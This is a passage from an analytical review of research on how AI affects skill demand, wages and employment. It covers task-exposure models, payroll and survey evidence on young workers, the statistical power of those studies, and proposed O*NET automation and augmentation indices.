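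More tasks go with higher pay and more jobs, as expected if employers want more of an occupation's work. More expertise goes with higher pay but fewer jobs, as expected if fewer people qualify. An exposure score that only counts the tasks AI could do leaves out the effect of expertise. If AI took over paralegals' legal research and left them with filing and scheduling, the model would predict lower pay and more competition for the jobs, whereas if AI took over the filing and scheduling instead, it would predict higher pay and less competition.

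Comparing the task lists is one source of error. The program that matched them classified keypunch data entry as a task file clerks had lost and computer data entry as one they had gained. One could just as well say that they kept the same task and got a better machine. Some of the "1977" tasks also date from before 1977, because the Dictionary reused earlier material.

The employment result has a more serious weakness. Tasks can disappear from a list for many reasons, so Autor and Thompson ran a second test that focused on automation. They used GPT-4.1, a language model, to identify the routine tasks in each occupation, then calculated how the expertise the occupation requires would change without them. Pay changed in the predicted direction, whether expertise was expected to rise or fall. Employment showed no clear effect until they dropped four occupations that had shrunk sharply, including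 telephone operators and textile machine operators. The estimated effect then became ten times as large and statistically clear.

Autor and Thompson dropped these four occupations because their model assumes that some tasks always remain for people, and automation and foreign competition had left people very little to do in these jobs. They also had to exclude typists, mail carriers and bank tellers, because the language model had labeled all their tasks as routine. The second test therefore provides little evidence about occupations in which a machine can do almost everything, which are the ones people worry about most.

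Accounting clerks' employment may also have fallen because the clerks became so productive that firms needed fewer of them. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility, but their model rules it out by assuming that the elasticity of demand is above one. The rise in clerks' pay seems to support their account, since weaker demand would normally lower pay. But average pay can also rise when less experienced clerks leave, and the data are not precise enough to separate this effect from a change in what the same people earn.

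Autor and Thompson observed, with some error, which tasks disappeared, and inferred that machines had taken them over because the tasks were routine. They didn't label technologies as augmenting or replacing, as the patent studies did. The effect on the workers who remained depended on the rest of the job.

### A few exposed tasks or many

Researchers have also tested Gans's point that AI's effect depends on how exposure is spread across a job's tasks. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which displaced operators, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. The tool gives economists more time for their other work and might raise demand for them.

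Suppose two occupations each have ten equally important tasks. In the first, every task has an exposure of 0.2. In the second, two tasks have an exposure of 1 and the other eight have an exposure of 0. Average exposure is 0.2 in both, but only workers in the second can move their time to tasks that AI doesn't affect.

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested such a model on résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023. They searched the résumés for employees who built AI applications at their firms, used language models to extract what the applications did, and matched those uses to O\*NET tasks. Their exposure measure therefore reflects the AI that a particular firm developed, not what AI could do in principle. It misses AI that firms buy. Even among firms that used AI intensively, only 49 percent did their own AI research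 and development, according to a survey they cite.

Firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't, so the researchers used the universities where each firm had usually recruited to find differences in adoption that had little to do with the firm's own prospects. If Boston University starts producing many more AI graduates, AI becomes cheaper for a bank that has always hired there than for one that hires elsewhere.

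When an occupation's average exposure was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5 percent over five years. When its exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5 percent. If both were one standard deviation higher, the share would fall by about 7 percent, half as much as average exposure alone would suggest.

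Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset much of the remaining loss. Within firms, highly paid occupations with high exposure shrank by about 3.1 percent relative to the least exposed. Across the economy, their share of employment rose slightly, because more of these jobs were in the firms that grew. The share of food preparation jobs fell even though AI hardly affected their tasks, because their employers were less likely to adopt it. A researcher who compared only exposed and unexposed occupations could therefore conclude that AI had replaced nobody, even if it had taken over many tasks.

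Hampole and colleagues looked for evidence that AI replaces labor before they built replacement into their model. They compared tasks within the same occupation, firm and year. When a task's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, the firm later advertised for related skills about 2 percent less. On this basis, they adopted the "operating assumption" that AI resembling a task replaces labor in that task.

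This is the weakest step, because an average can combine different effects. An application that flags suspicious payments resembles the task of checking payments. One bank might use it to employ fewer analysts, and another to let the same analysts catch more fraud. If slightly more firms did the first than the second, demand for the skill would fall a little on average, and the model would classify both cases as replacement. The researchers also didn't observe how workers spent their time, so they inferred the move to other tasks from the employment figures. Because the data end in 2023, they provide little evidence about generative AI, which firms can use without employing anyone to build it.

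### Who decides which skills are complementary?

The studies of patents, expertise and exposure deal mainly with occupations and tasks, but Frank and colleagues asked for models of skills. *Complement or substitute?* (Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues, 2024) compares demand for skills that AI supposedly complements with demand for skills it supposedly replaces. It uses about 10 million US job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. Advertisements from Britain, Australia and New Zealand bring the total to nearly 30 million.

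The researchers assumed which skills AI complements and which it replaces. They took seven groups of complementary skills, such as analytical thinking and resilience, and four groups of substitutable ones, such as customer service and summarizing, from earlier research. The advertisements can show whether employers ask for more of the skills on each list, but not whether the skills are on the right list. The researchers also dropped three groups that earlier research had proposed as substitutable, including prediction and forecasting, because they expected AI jobs to ask for these skills. That removed some of the skills most likely to contradict their hypothesis.

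All of the seven complementary groups except ethics and digital literacy appeared more often in advertisements for AI jobs, which listed at least one specialized AI skill. Only resilience came with a clearly higher salary, of about 5 percent. At US companies where more of the advertisements were for AI jobs, advertisements for other jobs listed complementary skills more often and substitutable skills less often.

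The US pattern for substitutable skills did not hold in Britain, Australia or New Zealand. Demand for these skills there was either higher where AI was more common or showed no clear difference. Mäkelä and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the trends hold across countries. They also admit that companies that use a lot of AI may be different kinds of companies, which need different skills for other reasons.

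The skill groups are loosely defined. An advertisement counts as asking for "language and text review" if it lists English or multilingualism, but a hotel that wants a Spanish-speaking receptionist isn't asking for text editing that AI could do. The resilience group includes tactfulness, which appears in about twice as many advertisements as resilience itself, so the 5 percent premium may be partly for tact. Most of the fall in substitutable skills comes from customer service. That could be a real effect of chatbots, but it isn't evidence about translation or summarizing.

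Job advertisements from companies that use AI may also just be more detailed. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) found that firms with more AI capability listed slightly more skills, both those typical of the occupation and others. Firms at the 75th percentile of AI capability listed about 0.4 more typical skills than firms at the 25th, when a typical advertisement lists ten. The paper suggests that AI helps firms understand what their jobs require. If so, part of the apparent demand for complementary skills may come from longer lists. Longer lists can't explain why substitutable skills were less common at US companies with more AI, so that finding is harder to dismiss.

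### A model of skills that still needs ratings of AI

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, come closest to the kind of model that Frank and colleagues wanted. It has five kinds of skill, including verbal, mathematical and manual skills. Workers choose occupations, build up skills by doing demanding tasks and can move when technology changes. For a task that people do, output is:

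y = ℓ × γ × f(h, r)

Here ℓ is the share of time a worker spends on the task, γ is how productive people are at it, h is the worker's skills and r is the skills the task requires. The function f measures how well h and r match. Augmentation raises γ, while automation lets machines do the task instead. Althoff and Reichardt add a third possibility, simplification, which lowers r. For example, AI simplifies a task if it helps an inexperienced paralegal write a contract that used to require years of practice.

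Simplification can help low-skilled workers and hurt skilled ones even though nobody loses a task to a machine. It widens the pool of people who can do a job, much as removing expert tasks does in Autor and Thompson's model. A study that recorded only augmentation and replacement might count simplification as augmentation and wrongly predict that experienced workers would benefit.

Althoff and Reichardt estimated the human side of the model from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979, with data on their skills, jobs and pay. For the AI side, they instead had several language models rate how far AI could augment, automate or simplify each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress.

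In the moderate scenario, verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs. Administrative occupations shrink, and construction and manufacturing occupations become more important. The effects on wages depend heavily on who adopts AI:

| Moderate scenario | Everyone adopts AI | Adoption costs more for less skilled workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average wages | +28% | +0.3% |
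| Ratio of high wages to low wages | −24% | −15% |

High and low wages here are the 90th and 10th percentiles of wages. Adding adoption costs removes almost all of the predicted gain in average wages but less than half of the predicted fall in inequality.

The researchers found that the ratings agreed with experts' assessments, with productivity gains in experiments and with changes in the skills listed in job advertisements. Most exposure scores have been checked less thoroughly. But the wage and employment results are predictions for a future scenario, so no one can yet compare them with outcomes. A single measure of verbal skill is also too broad for many practical questions. A paralegal uses verbal skill both to summarize a deposition and to get a reluctant witness to talk, and AI may affect demand for these two abilities very differently.

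### What happens when researchers decide who gets AI

Controlled experiments avoid several of these problems. Researchers randomly choose who may use AI, so differences between the groups are unlikely to come from the kind of people or firms that adopt it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found gains of 20 to 60 percent in such experiments, which is good evidence that AI helped people with the tasks they were given.

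On simple tasks, inexperienced and weaker workers usually gained the most. Althoff and Reichardt say they added simplification to the model because of this pattern, citing experiments that include recent ones by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) and Cruces and colleagues (2026). On complex tasks, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that less skilled workers gained more in some studies and highly skilled workers gained more in others.

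Their review rates tasks on how much knowledge they require, how clear the goal is, how much they depend on other tasks and how much context a worker needs. A task counts as complex if it is demanding in at least three of these ways. Summarizing a document would usually count as simple. Preparing a case for trial would probably count as complex, because it requires legal knowledge, depends on other people's work and requires knowing the history of the case. Since more than 70 percent of the experiments used simple tasks, the finding that AI helps novices most may not apply to much of what professionals do. Most of the experiments also used OpenAI's GPT models or tools based on them. The review appeared in September 2025, so all of the experiments predate the systems people use in late 2026.

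Even a large gain on a simple task may not be augmentation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that novices sometimes gain through "passive pasting", which means that they hand in the AI's output without changing it. Suppose researchers score contracts from 0 to 10:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| New paralegal | 4 | 7 |
| Experienced paralegal | 7 | 8 |
| AI alone | – | 7 |

The new paralegal gains three points with AI and the experienced one gains only one, so AI appears to help novices most. But the new paralegal's contract is no better than the one AI produces alone, while the experienced paralegal still adds something, so an employer might hire fewer beginners. Researchers can check for this by also scoring work that AI does alone. If they only compare people with and without AI, they may conclude that AI trains beginners well when it could replace them.

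Experiments on performance also don't show whether employers would hire more people or fewer, because they measure only the speed or quality of participants' work on a task. A firm can get more work from each beginner and still need fewer of them, which would fit the fall in young workers' employment that *Canaries in the Coal Mine* found where people used Claude mostly to automate work.

An experiment can measure hiring decisions. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) used computer-generated CVs that either mentioned no AI skills, included the candidate's own claim to have them, or listed a certificate from a company, a professional body or a university. This shows whether knowing how to use AI helps a candidate, but not whether AI has made the candidate's other skills more or less valuable. Researchers could adapt the design to test that by sending law firms CVs that emphasize either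 legal research or interviewing clients. If firms that use AI preferred the CVs that emphasize interviewing more strongly than other firms did, that would be fairly direct evidence about demand for both skills.

### Estimates that later data could prove wrong

Researchers have yet to estimate how demand for each skill responds to current AI and then check those estimates against later outcomes. Hampole and colleagues used real outcomes and found that AI exposure explained about 14 percent of the variation in how occupations' shares of employment changed. But they measured this on the same years they used to build the model, so the result doesn't show whether the model can predict later changes. Althoff and Reichardt make predictions about skills and current AI, but it is too early to test them.

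To make such a test possible, a researcher could publish a model's prediction that demand for legal research skills will fall by 20 percent and demand for interviewing skills will rise by 10 percent over three years at law firms that adopt AI, compared with similar firms that don't. The researcher would have to define the skills and choose the comparison firms in advance. If demand for both skills then fell, the model would be wrong about interviewing, even if it had explained past data well.

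Job advertisements alone would not be enough to test the prediction, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) proposes linking them to records that match workers with employers. Researchers could then see whether a law firm that stopped advertising for research skills also employed fewer paralegals, paid them differently or gave them other work. Researchers do not yet know the size, or even the direction, of AI's effect on demand for most skills. In September 2026, Bick and colleagues still described the effect of generative AI on productivity, wages and employment as "a central question".

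## Why do studies of employment reach different answers?

Without a tested model of which skills AI replaces, most economists who study employment rank occupations by their AI exposure scores and check whether the more exposed ones have done worse since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of these studies report a large fall in young people's employment, while others find no rise in unemployment and no unusual change in the mix of jobs. Much of the conflict arises because the studies measure different outcomes for different groups of workers, but some of the findings do contradict each other.

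### The comparison before and after ChatGPT

Economists call the usual method difference-in-differences. They take the change in employment in more exposed occupations and subtract the change in less exposed ones:

Effect = (E₁ − E₀) − (L₁ − L₀)

E is employment in the more exposed occupations, L is employment in the less exposed ones, and 0 and 1 mark the dates before and after.

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. Its August 2026 revision found that from November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If both groups start at 100, the exposed group ends at 89 and the other at 110, so the effect is −21 points. The exposed group would have reached 110 had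 it kept pace, and 89 is 19 percent below that, which is the study's headline figure.

The calculation uses growth in the less exposed occupations to estimate how the more exposed ones would have grown without AI, which is reasonable only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic found that workers in the most exposed occupations earn 47 percent more than those in occupations with no observed exposure and are more likely to have graduate degrees (17.4 percent compared with 4.5 percent). During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more in the less exposed group, because more of its jobs are in person. The two groups may also react differently to interest rates or a hiring slump.

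The method also works only if AI does not affect employment in the comparison group. Suppose each group would have stayed at 100 workers without AI, and AI leads 10 young people to take less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones. The exposed group then has 90 workers and the comparison group has 110, so exposed employment appears 18 percent too low, although only 10 people moved and nobody is out of work. If AI instead reduced employment equally in all occupations, the comparison would show no effect.

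### What the payroll records show

ADP runs payrolls for US firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. The Stanford economists use its records only for full-time employees of firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This sample includes 3.5 to 5 million people a month, enough to study young workers in particular occupations.

Experienced workers show no gap like the one among young workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring. They became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly diverged, but the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

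The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate work. When an occupation's automated use was one standard deviation higher, employment of its youngest workers grew about 10 percentage points less. The November 2025 version reported that young workers' employment grew where use was most augmentative. With newer usage data, the pattern for automation remains, but augmentative use has no clear relationship with the youngest workers' employment.

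The headline figure is also now calculated differently. The November 2025 version reported a 16 percent relative decline after adjusting for anything that affected a whole firm, so it mainly compared exposed and unexposed workers with the same employer. The 19 percent figure does not include this adjustment, so the two cannot be compared directly. Without the adjustment, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

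The older method now gives less certain results. In the first version of the study, from August 2025, the within-firm decline for the most exposed fifth was about 11 percent. With newer data and better matching of job titles to occupations, the same method gives about 5 percent, which could be due to chance. For the second most exposed fifth, the estimate rose from about 10 to 12 percent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the gap AI caused. Adjusting for firms can also remove part of a real effect. If AI led software companies to shrink overall, a comparison within each company would miss that effect.

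Other records support the direction of the finding. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger with similar results for junior workers. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau analyzed US government records and found a pattern by age and industry that is consistent with the finding, though the analysis compares industries rather than occupations.

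### Why the totals hardly move

If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8 percent of an occupation and their number falls by 16 percent, total employment in the occupation falls by only about 1.3 percent (0.08 × 16). Modest growth among older colleagues would hide that decline. In the payroll sample, total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 percent for all occupations. The Stanford economists conclude that there is no sign of widespread displacement. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update from the same project, reports that employment grew by 0.1 percent in highly exposed occupations and 1.1 percent in the least exposed between July 2025 and July 2026.

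The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, studies the whole labor market. It tracks the occupational mix, or the distribution of workers across occupations (Axios, *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI*, 2025). In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix changed much as it had when personal computers and the early internet arrived. If AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would work in the jobs at greatest risk (Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*). An update in early 2026 also found that people from jobs highly exposed to AI were not staying unemployed for longer (Fortune, 2026). The lab's analysis of October 14, 2026 found no link between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*).

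These results are good evidence against mass displacement but provide little evidence about young workers. Suppose exposed occupations employ 40 percent of all workers, 8 percent of the workers in those occupations are young, and the number of these young workers falls by 16 percent. If those who leave don't take other jobs, the exposed occupations' share of all workers falls from 40 to 39.7 percent. Such a small change in the occupational mix would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary movement of workers between jobs, and the mix doesn't reflect changes within occupations.

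### Unemployment can stay flat while hiring falls

Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment as their main outcome because they considered it the most direct measure of harm, since an unemployed person wants a job and has not found one. Using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, they compared workers in the top quarter of observed exposure with those whose occupations score zero. The gap in unemployment between the two groups has grown slightly since ChatGPT's release, but the increase could easily be due to chance. Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat.

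Massenkoff and McCrory also counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. The share who started jobs in unexposed occupations stayed at about 2 percent a month. The share who started jobs in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and its average since ChatGPT's release was 14 percent below the 2022 level. This fall is barely statistically significant, and Massenkoff and McCrory warn that surveys often record job changes inaccurately. They found no such fall among workers over 25.

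Unemployment can stay flat while fewer young people enter an occupation. Suppose an occupation employs 100 people aged 22 to 25. Each year 25 of them turn 26, and employers hire 25 new graduates aged 22. If employers start hiring only 20 a year, the occupation will have 80 young workers after four years, though nobody has lost a job. The people who weren't hired don't count as unemployed if they found other work, went back to college or stopped looking. Those looking for a first job have no previous occupation, so researchers can't assign them to the exposed group.

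Employers' accounts fit this explanation. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that human resource executives say AI's effects are clearer in merged roles and avoided hiring.

Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, look for AI-related job loss in California's unemployment insurance claims, which can reveal layoffs but not graduates whom no one hired. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* cites a paper by the same team with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed college-educated workers in California. In the payroll records, by contrast, young workers' separations did not rise.

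Two September 2026 studies of new graduates show how much the answer depends on the outcome measured and the group studied. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, ranks graduates by how exposed their college major is to AI. For the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the household survey and finds no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

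Both results could be right. If a fifth of graduates had the most exposed majors, and nothing changed for the rest, a 5-point fall in that group's employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only one point. A graduate who takes a worse-paid job adds to the earnings loss but not to unemployment. Fairlie and Wu checked whether the official rate missed discouraged graduates. Counting those who said they wanted a job raised graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. This makes it less likely that the Census result mainly reflects people who gave up looking for work, though some graduates may have gone on to further study.

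### How large an effect could the surveys miss?

A study that finds no effect may have had little chance of detecting one. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate from the uncertainty in their results that they could detect a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point among exposed workers relative to unexposed ones. Exposed workers' unemployment rate is about 3 percent, so they should be able to detect a doubling to 6 percent, as in a severe recession for office workers, but probably not a rise to 3.5 percent.

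That blind spot covers a lot of people. The US labor force is about 170 million. If a quarter of them are in the exposed group, a rise of half a percentage point in that group's unemployment rate would mean over 200,000 more people unemployed.

Even a one-point effect might be missed. If an estimate of one point is just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level, its standard error is about half a point. When the true effect is exactly one point, random error will push the estimate below that threshold about half the time. The true effect would have to be about 1.4 points for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A finding of "no significant effect" is therefore compatible with no effect or with one large enough to matter to policymakers.

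Results for particular jobs are much less precise. Each month the household survey includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, according to *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. With 35 developers in the sample, chance alone typically shifts the count by about six people, or 17 percent (1/√35), which is about as much as a real 16 percent fall in employment would. The survey's estimate of young developers' employment often jumps by 20 percent or more from one month to the next. Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging over months and occupations, but the survey interviews the same households repeatedly, so twelve months of data contain much less than twelve times the information in one month.

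The survey has also deteriorated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no household data for October 2025 because of a federal government shutdown, which left a gap in every monthly series drawn from the survey. About 90 percent of eligible households responded in the early 2010s, but fewer than 70 percent did by 2025. Lower response makes estimates noisier and can bias them, for example if unemployed graduates who move home are harder to reach than those with jobs.

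The bureau's Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics come from a far larger survey of employers, but the bureau cautions against using them as a time series. Each release combines six half-yearly rounds of data collected over three years. Suppose employment in an occupation fell by 12 percent just after the fourth round. A simple average of the six rounds would show a drop of only 4 percent. The actual method is more complicated, but older answers still affect the new estimates, and changes in occupation codes also make releases harder to compare.

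### Payroll records against a national survey

The American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, allows a better check on the payroll findings, although its latest data are from 2024. The Stanford economists used both sources to compare employment growth between 2022 and 2024 for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Growth in the most exposed fifth was 13.2 percentage points lower in the payroll sample and 2.2 points lower in the survey, where the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher. Sampling error in the survey is much too small to explain the difference.

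The two sources agree about some industries and disagree sharply about others:

| Gap between most and least exposed, 2022–2024 | Payroll sample | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | −11 points | −5 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |
| Goods-producing industries | −4 points | +6 points |

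Professional, information and financial services employ 34 percent of young workers in the payroll sample but only 22 percent in the national survey. The sample also has few very small firms, and it includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout. If young programmers took jobs at startups instead of established companies, the payroll records would show the decline at established companies but miss the startup jobs. The results were similar when the economists included firms that entered or left the data, but very small firms remained rare.

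The national survey is also hard to compare across years. The Census Bureau revised its population estimates for 2024, mainly to improve its count of migrants, and advises against comparing totals across years where possible. If the economists count respondents without the bureau's weights and include only full-time employees, the gap grows from 1.9 to 4.2 points, which is still less than a third of the payroll figure. The 19 percent is therefore best read as a finding about ADP's sample of firms. National data support it well for professional and financial work but provide little support for it in the economy as a whole.

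### Interest rates, remote work and the pandemic

ChatGPT was released eight months after the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, as the post-pandemic hiring boom was fading. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, reports that job advertisements on Indeed stayed below their year-earlier level for almost four years, until September 2026, although they had stopped falling well before then. Hiring was therefore weak for much of the period in which researchers have looked for AI's effects.

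Weak hiring could produce the payroll result even if AI had no effect. In a simple example, law firms hire only 22-year-old graduates and warehouses hire only 18-year-olds. Nobody quits, and both cut hiring by a fifth. After four years, the law firms have a fifth fewer workers aged 22 to 25. The warehouses have as many as before, because they hired all their 22- to 25-year-olds before the cut. Law firms are more exposed to AI, so the gap would look like an effect of AI. However, the Stanford economists found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where differences in the age of entry should matter less.

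They also tested several rival explanations by adjusting for other features of occupations. Here are the results for workers aged 22 to 25, comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed between November 2022 and June 2026:

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
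| Share of college graduates | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Interest rates appear to explain little of the gap, which kept widening after rates had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from periods before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations made little difference.

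Adjusting for education changes the result most. It halves the gap and leaves it only weakly distinguishable from zero, and with all three adjustments the gap could be due to chance. The economists give two possible interpretations. Graduates' jobs may have suffered for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the adjustment properly removes a rival cause. Or AI may be good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, and then the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The data aren't enough to tell which is right, partly because there are few jobs to compare. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates.

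Studies disagree about the role of remote work because they use different data. The economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. The Stanford team repeated their calculation as closely as possible on payroll records, and found that AI exposure remained related to junior hiring while remote work no longer was. Fairlie and Wu used the household survey and found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work.

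It is also unclear when exposed jobs began to decline. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* argues that the decline came before ChatGPT's release, and the Stanford economists now report a similar pattern. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed early in the pandemic, then lost about 30 from mid-2020 to mid-2026. The first 13 points of that loss had returned them to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. In the November 2025 version of their study, the economists had reported that exposure did not meaningfully predict young workers' employment before language models spread.

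The economists argue that a simple return to normal should have stopped in late 2022, which is a fair point against the pandemic as the only cause. But the decline was, on average, no faster after ChatGPT (17 points in 43 months) than before it (13 points in about 29 months). If AI caused the later part, it replaced an earlier cause and produced a decline of almost the same pace.

### Does the exposure score matter?

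In the payroll data, the choice of exposure score changes the size of the result more than its direction. With five alternative scores, employment of young workers fell by 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed fifth and grew in the least exposed fifths.

The choice of score seems to matter more in household data, where the effects are smaller relative to the noise. Dominski and Lee (2025) used ratings by AI models to build a score that changes as AI improves, and found that greater exposure was associated with higher unemployment and shorter hours. Massenkoff and McCrory used a score based partly on actual use of Claude and found no clear effect on unemployment. The two studies also cover different periods and compare different groups, so the score may not be the only reason their results differ.

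### Firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

All exposure scores can count workers as exposed even if their employers don't use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) avoided this problem by surveying workers about their use of AI. The survey, run with Statistics Denmark, covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including legal professionals, software developers and teachers, and 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered it in late 2024. The study linked their answers to government records of monthly pay, hours and occupation, and compared people who used AI chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

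Two years after the release, chatbots had made no measurable difference to users' pay or hours. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent, so low statistical power does not explain this result. The result also held for daily users.

Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut their employment of young workers more than other workplaces did. If firms were replacing beginners with chatbots, we would expect a larger decline where firms had adopted them. This comparison is the strongest evidence so far that something else contributed to the decline.

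AI could still be responsible. About 40 percent of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them at work anyway, so the comparison workplaces were not free of AI. A firm may also stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work later, or because competitors that use AI have taken its customers. The records also end in December 2024, before AI systems could do many of the long tasks they do now. In the US payroll data, employment of exposed young workers fell most, by about 19 percent, in the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of the workforce. This suggests that AI played a role, although those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

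In Denmark, the work itself did change. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted AI had taken on new tasks because of it, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. Among all users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. An employment study with data only on workers' occupations and employers would not detect these changes.

Occupation codes can also make changed work look like lost jobs. Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have switched occupations, often into IT support or office work. Some of these moves are probably real, since the earnings of people who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. Others could be new titles for jobs that AI has altered. If a more exposed and a less exposed category each have 100 jobs, and employers give 10 of the exposed jobs titles that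 belong in the other category, the counts become 90 and 110. That is the same 18 percent shortfall as if 10 people had changed jobs. ADP matches job titles to a 2010 list of occupations, and about 30 percent of the workers in the Stanford sample have no recorded title. The economists fill in what they can from each person's earlier or later jobs, which works only if the person's occupation has not changed in the meantime.

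## Which new data would close the gaps, and who is collecting them?

Employment studies would disagree less if researchers knew which firms use AI, what their workers spend time on and why people leave. Several kinds of data could help, but they answer different questions, and most of them exist only in part:

| Data | What researchers could estimate | Main cost | Available in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
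| Separate ratings of how far AI can automate and augment each task | Which work AI could take over and which it could assist | Checking the ratings | Proposed for O\*NET |
| Firms' AI use linked to staff records | Whether hiring, pay and departures change after a firm adopts AI | More reporting by employers | In Denmark, for 11 occupations |
| Repeated surveys of the same workers | Whether people's own tasks change | Keeping track of people for years | Rarely |
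| AI companies' usage records | Which tasks people hand over to AI | Protecting privacy and trade secrets | Only the statistics that companies publish |

### Rating automation and augmentation separately

In June 2026, Putka and colleagues proposed 16 AI indices for O\*NET. Twelve of them form six pairs, each with one rating for automation and one for augmentation. The pairs cover single tasks, all of an occupation's tasks together, single helpful behaviors outside the task list, all of those behaviors together, the whole job, and individual job advertisements. Two of the remaining indices rate whether AI has the knowledge and skills an occupation requires, and the other two mark which skills are related to AI.

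The proposal defines automation as AI acting without human approval, and augmentation as AI assisting people who remain responsible for the decisions. These definitions are clearer than a single exposure score, but they don't distinguish losing work from keeping it. If AI drafts every contract and a paralegal only reads and approves the drafts, this would count as augmentation, although most of the paralegal's hours on contracts may be gone.

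Several language models would produce the ratings. Each would receive a description of what current AI can do, a task statement, a definition of automation or augmentation, and a scale with its scores explained. It would rate the task several times, and O\*NET would average the results, first within each model and then across models. Rating about 20,000 task statements twice each, with four models and five runs, would produce about 800,000 ratings. Experts could hardly supply that many, but software could repeat them whenever a task list changed or AI improved. The reviewers also want O\*NET to show users how the ratings change over time.

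To validate the indices, Putka and colleagues would first measure how much the ratings vary between runs of one model and between models. They would then predict how the indices should correlate with one another, with earlier exposure scores and, in some cases, with independent experts' ratings. For example, an occupation's automation rating should be similar whether a model rates its tasks one by one or all together. Ratings of different things, such as tasks and helpful behavior, should agree less. If they agree just as closely, the indices might mostly reflect the method that produced them.

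These checks can expose careless or redundant ratings, but they only compare judgments with other judgments, so they would miss mistakes the models share. O\*NET could run a harder test with its own surveys by publishing the ratings and then checking whether the tasks the models rated as automatable became less common among the workers it surveyed next. At the pace of its August 2026 release, it could make the first comparisons within a few years.

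Ratings of behavior outside the task list would be harder to trust, because O\*NET has no lists of such behavior. Language models would write the lists, with entries such as volunteering to mentor junior staff, and then rate how well AI could do each item. O\*NET would also have to replace models as they age, and a new model may give different ratings for the same tasks and the same AI. Having both the old and new models rate everything once would show how much of a change in the ratings came from the switch.

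All the indices except those that use advertisements would also inherit O\*NET's delay in dropping tasks that people no longer do.

### Why people leave, and whether their employer uses AI

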